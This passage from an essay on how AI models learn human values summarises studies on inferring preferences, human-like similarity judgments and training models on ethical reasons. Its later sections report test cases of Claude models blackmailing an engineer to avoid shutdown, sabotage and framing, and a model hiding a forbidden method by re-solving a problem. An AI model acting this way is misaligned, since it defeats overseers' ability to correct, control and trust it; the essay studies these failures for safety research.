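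Observing the shoppers' choices wouldn't correct the mistake. A learner that applied the softmax formula with *b* = 1 would conclude that the pair on the right was worth ln(0.40 / 0.12) ≈ 1.2 units more to shoppers than the pair on the left. To avoid this, the learner would have to know that the pairs were identical and attribute the difference to how people choose rather than to what they want.

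### When Sam says one thing and does another

In the stockings study, stated reasons and behavior pointed to the same wrong answer, but the two often conflict. Sam drinks coffee on 80% of mornings, but suppose he says he would rather drink tea. He may want tea and keep giving in to habit, or he may want coffee and say otherwise because tea sounds healthier.

Suppose a value learner considers both explanations equally likely at first, and each would lead Sam to drink coffee on 80% of mornings. His conduct then tells the learner nothing about which is true. What he says does, provided the learner knows how often each kind of person would say it. If 90% of people who want tea say so, and 30% of people who want coffee also claim to prefer tea, then

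*P*(Sam wants tea) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

If 80% of people who want coffee claim to prefer tea, the probability falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. An assistant that did Sam's shopping should probably buy more tea in the first case, but in the second it has learned almost nothing from him about which drink he wants.

A learner that ignored what Sam says would buy coffee, and one that believed everything he says would buy tea. Each would be assuming something about his sincerity that neither his words nor his conduct can establish. Text contains many such assumptions, for example that people exaggerate how healthily they want to live. But it also contains millions of flattering self-descriptions, and a model may have trouble learning how much to discount them if it learns from writers who believed their own.

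The learner could look for other evidence, such as what Sam orders on Sunday for the week ahead. If he orders tea on Sundays and drinks coffee on Mondays, habit becomes a more plausible explanation. Even then, the learner has to assume that Sam's choices in advance are closer to what he wants than his choices in the moment.

Text also gives more weight to people who write a lot. A model may have read far more about why tenants fall behind on rent from landlords, lawyers and journalists than from tenants. And nobody has written from experience about situations that don't exist yet. If a company offers to keep a dead parent's voice available for conversation, a model can draw on what people have written about grief and privacy, but not on the regrets of anyone who has lived with such a service for thirty years.

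### What learned machinery would add

A reusable computation could help with the voice service. Even if no one had written about a similar case, a model could estimate how a particular daughter would react by combining its representations of her attachments, her beliefs about what her father would have wanted, and her fear of forgetting him. It might also detect some rationalizations by finding where people's stated reasons diverge from their actions.

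If the machinery is human-like, however, it may have human biases. A model that understood people by simulation might attribute its own preferences to them. One that relied on a theory might assume, as people seem to, that others are more rational than they are. It would then read Sam's lapses as preferences and keep buying him coffee. People checking the model's work would have trouble spotting such errors because they would be inclined to make the same ones. For learning human values, a model that accurately inferred what people want by a method no human uses would be better than one that faithfully copied human mind reading.

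A model can also have machinery for understanding motives without sharing them. A negotiator can work out that a kidnapper fears humiliation without wanting to spare him from it. Understanding a motive and sharing it can be connected inside a model, since strengthening Claude's vector for desperation made it more likely to blackmail someone. But that connection gave the model a human weakness without making it care about desperate people.

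### Whether human-like similarity judgments help

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a learner picks up human values more easily if it represents the world as people do. They used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, or no longer bringing wine to the house of a friend who is a recovering alcoholic. People in the United States rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty, fairness and loyalty. Another group rated how similar the actions were.

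The researchers also obtained similarity judgments from 20 language models, most of them small ones that turn sentences into lists of numbers. They measured how human-like each model was by correlating its judgments with people's. The correlations were low, from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4 (2023) had the highest.

A simple learning program then used one model's similarity judgments to learn people's ratings. It made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, with ten offered each time. After each choice, it received a score based on the human rating. Next, it chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback.

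Similarity matters because the program has to guess the score of a new action from the scores of familiar ones. Wynn and colleagues work through a simplified case with two familiar actions. If their scores are *y*₁ and *y*₂, measured from a neutral point, the guess for a new action is

*c*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *d*)

Here *c* is the similarity of the new action to each familiar one, and *d* is the similarity of the familiar ones to each other. Suppose people rate stealing candy and stealing a quarter 40 points below neutral, and *d* is 0.6. If the program treats stealing a bicycle as very similar to both (*c* = 0.8), it will predict that people rate it 40 points below neutral too. If it treats stealing a bicycle as only slightly similar (*c* = 0.2), it will predict a rating only 10 points below neutral, and it may not learn that people object until after it has stolen one.

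The results mostly fit this analysis. On the new actions, programs that used more human-like judgments chose actions that people rated more highly. The correlation was 0.63 for morality and at least 0.23 for eight other scales, but −0.24 for how difficult people found each action. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual to follow from a shared view of the actions.

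During the first 1,000 choices the correlations were weaker, between 0.08 and 0.36. For four scales, including morality, programs with more human-like judgments chose slightly more actions that people rated below 50. Most of these actions were rated only just below 50, and the same programs chose far fewer of the worst actions.

More human-like models might simply be better models. To check, the researchers gradually blended each model's similarity judgments with people's, and the programs improved in every case. A program that judged similarity by the length of the descriptions chose immoral actions 594 times in 1,000, compared with 38 for a program that used people's own similarity judgments. When the goal was to find long descriptions, the length-based program did better during the first phase. Human-like similarity judgments therefore help with human values, but not with every task.

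Wynn and colleagues compared answers about similarity, not the processes behind them, so this result does not clearly favor the machinery explanation. A model could learn from written explanations that stealing candy resembles stealing a bicycle. The experiment also skipped the hardest parts of value learning. People told the program how they rated each action, so it never had to infer their values from their behavior, and the researchers built it to seek high ratings, so it had no other goal.

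Nine language models, including GPT-4o, also made the choices themselves. They almost never chose an immoral action, so greater human-likeness could do little to improve their scores, and its correlation with those scores was only 0.1. These models had already had extensive post-training, so it is hard to say how much of their good behavior came from how they represented the actions.

### Inferring the value behind a choice

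An assistant usually has to learn from choices instead of ratings. A patient might keep choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant will recommend a surgeon who explains things well if it infers that she values being involved in decisions, but not if it infers that she likes family doctors.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Deep Value Benchmark* to introduce their test of which inference models make. They combined 11 values, such as justice, avoiding harm and respect for tradition, with 20 superficial preferences, such as formal or informal language. A model read 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user's choices between AI tools. The user always chose the tool with one value and one superficial feature over a tool with a different value and the opposite feature. For instance, the user might always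 choose a tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally.

The researchers then swapped the writing styles in the test question, so the tool that avoided harm wrote informally and the one that promoted justice wrote formally. They asked the model to predict which tool the user would choose and measured how often its prediction followed the value rather than the style.

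Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, released in 2024 and 2025, followed the value in only 30% of about 105,000 trials. Every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the superficial features. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

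However, the examples don't determine an answer, because the user's choices fit both explanations perfectly. A model that follows the formal language has made no logical error. More examples of the same kind can't settle the question, and the models scored almost the same with 40 examples as with 5. The test measures which premise a model uses when the evidence fits more than one explanation, and these models mostly used the premise that people choose tools for their surface features.

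Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't test whether people assume the same. Their participants were told which value a user preferred and predicted the matching choice 91% of the time, but none took the harder main test, in which the value has to be inferred. If people also went by formal language on that test, the models' low scores would show that they share a human assumption. If people went by the value, the scores would show that these models either hadn't picked up people's assumption from text or had picked it up and didn't use it.

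The models also did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed. They could connect a stated value to a choice but had trouble inferring the value from choices. GPT-4o had similar trouble inferring Jason's desires from his actions. Both results suggest that models of that generation could know a great deal about human values and still fail to recognize a particular person's.

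When two explanations fit a patient's choices equally well, the best practical response may be to ask. The assistant would learn more about the patient by asking one question about a surgeon who explains things well than by observing another forty visits to family doctors.

### Whether text carries usable values

Some writers think text provides much of what a model needs to learn human values. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that older fears about AI assumed a system that would pursue whatever goal its designers specified, and that a small mistake in the goal could be disastrous. Developers instead built systems that imitate human writing, which is full of standards. Someone who makes an excuse, for example, admits that a standard exists and asks for an exception. To predict how others will respond to the excuse, a model has to learn something about the standard.

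On this view, pretraining gives the model a rough sense of what people consider fair, helpful or harmful, and post-training selects from it. The essay cites a March 2026 study of thousands of human decisions in strategic games. When players met repeatedly and could return favors or retaliate, models with only pretraining predicted people's choices better than post-trained ones by a ratio of nearly ten to one. Post-trained models did better in games played only once, where people's choices were closer to game-theoretic recommendations.

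The study supports the claim that pretraining teaches models how people treat one another. It doesn't show that the models want to treat anyone well, as the essay acknowledges. The essay argues that a model that has learned people's standards for treating one another is much easier to train to follow them. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the one the title suggests.

The essay also points out that recent models misbehave in familiar ways. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, sometimes reached an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again in a permitted way to avoid detection. The Cosmos Institute compares this to a professional cutting corners under pressure, and concludes that models "inherit all of us", including our faults. This may be right about where the behavior comes from, but knowing that people also hide their shortcuts does little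 to make the behavior less worrying.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that models resemble people because they imitate them, but doubts that the resemblance will last under other kinds of training. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he argues that today's models owe most of their abilities to predicting text and much less to reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers. He estimates that even if reinforcement learning used half the computing power, it might supply only 0.01% of the information a model gains from training.

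A commenter objected that we can learn little about values from this figure. Storing facts about every bakery in Norway takes a lot of information, but specifying a goal may take very little, and the goal matters far more. This is a good objection because a small change to a model's goal could redirect how it uses everything it knows. Someone replied that pretraining also influences goals. A pretrained model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once it can use tools, it can act on such expectations in ways that still reflect how people behave.

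In the discussion of another essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of AI systems in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find that they have invented whole new sciences. They could not have learned from human text which of their new ideas were worth keeping, so Byrnes thinks they would have had to judge ideas by whether they achieved results. After enough of this learning, he argues, the kindness that came from human text would be diluted away.

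He applies the same reasoning to training that gives a model a good character. Suppose that everywhere in the training text, people who said "I'm going to be honest" immediately lied. Training a model to describe itself as honest would then make it lie. Such training works because the model has learned from human text that people's descriptions of themselves match what they do, at least roughly. The more later training moves the model away from that text, the less reason there is to expect the method to work.

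One participant in the discussion thought it more likely than not that developers could preserve a good character by renewing the training as the system learned. Another pointed out that people also judge ideas by their results, yet have invented many sciences without losing their social instincts. Byrnes answers that learning new facts doesn't weaken people's wants, because their wants are separate from their beliefs in a way that a language model's are not. He also believes that language models can't do the kind of learning his argument depends on, so it is mostly a warning about what might replace them or be added to them.

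If Byrnes is right, neither explanation offers much long-term comfort, because both trace the model's human qualities to predicting human text. But a system rewarded only for results could keep its understanding of people long after it had stopped acting in their interests. It would still have to bargain with them, persuade them or get around them, and knowing what they want would help.

### Training a model on reasons

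Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing what models learn from explanations with what they learn from behavior alone, although it concerns how the model itself acts. The researchers wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) misbehaved 22% of the time.

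The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also didn't give in but more often discussed the ethics of its decision. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much text.

Another set of examples worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text, although it looked much less like the tests. In these examples, a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. The result depended on the quality of that advice. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and when the researchers skipped that step, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a broader set of automated checks.

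Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can be more effective than only showing it the right actions. This fits the inheritance explanation, since written reasons had an effect that behavior alone didn't. The model must also have learned something reusable, because what it learned from advising users carried over to resisting temptation itself. The study doesn't show whether what it learned resembles human moral reasoning. It also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons, because the examples with more ethical discussion may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully the AI considered its options.

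The study is more informative about the gap between what a model knows and how it acts. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice that later improved its own behavior, so it could already explain why blackmail was wrong, at least with suitable instructions. Yet it sometimes chose blackmail. The training mostly changed the situations in which the model used what it knew.

The researchers think Claude fell back on what it learned in pretraining, because its earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. In a dramatic scenario, it may have continued the story as science fiction would, with an AI that turns on its makers. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this account is right, the model inherited from human writers an assumption about how AIs behave and then acted on it.

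To counter that assumption, the researchers further trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In smaller models the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that the dilution Byrnes predicts doesn't happen quickly. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

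Researchers also found that a trained model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think?" The model had learned a set of values as facts about Claude without fully adopting them as its own. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which never misbehaved on the blackmail tests.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was less encouraging. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on situations like the tests improved test scores much more than behavior elsewhere. They reported the methods that worked best on a few kinds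 of misconduct, while Lindsey was describing the usual result.

Poor generalization could mean that a model has learned how to behave in particular settings rather than a value that applies to all of them, which would resemble GPT-4o's inconsistent answers about fruit and films. But a model could also understand a value well and still fail to act on it in some settings. Lindsey's assessment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so it doesn't support either explanation of how models understand people.

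Developers could try to find out by reading a model's reasoning, but Lindsey reports that this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model trained to give admirable reasons might, like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, give explanations that sound right but have little to do with its choices. To rule that out, researchers would have to change the internal activity that represents a reason and see whether the model's decision changes.
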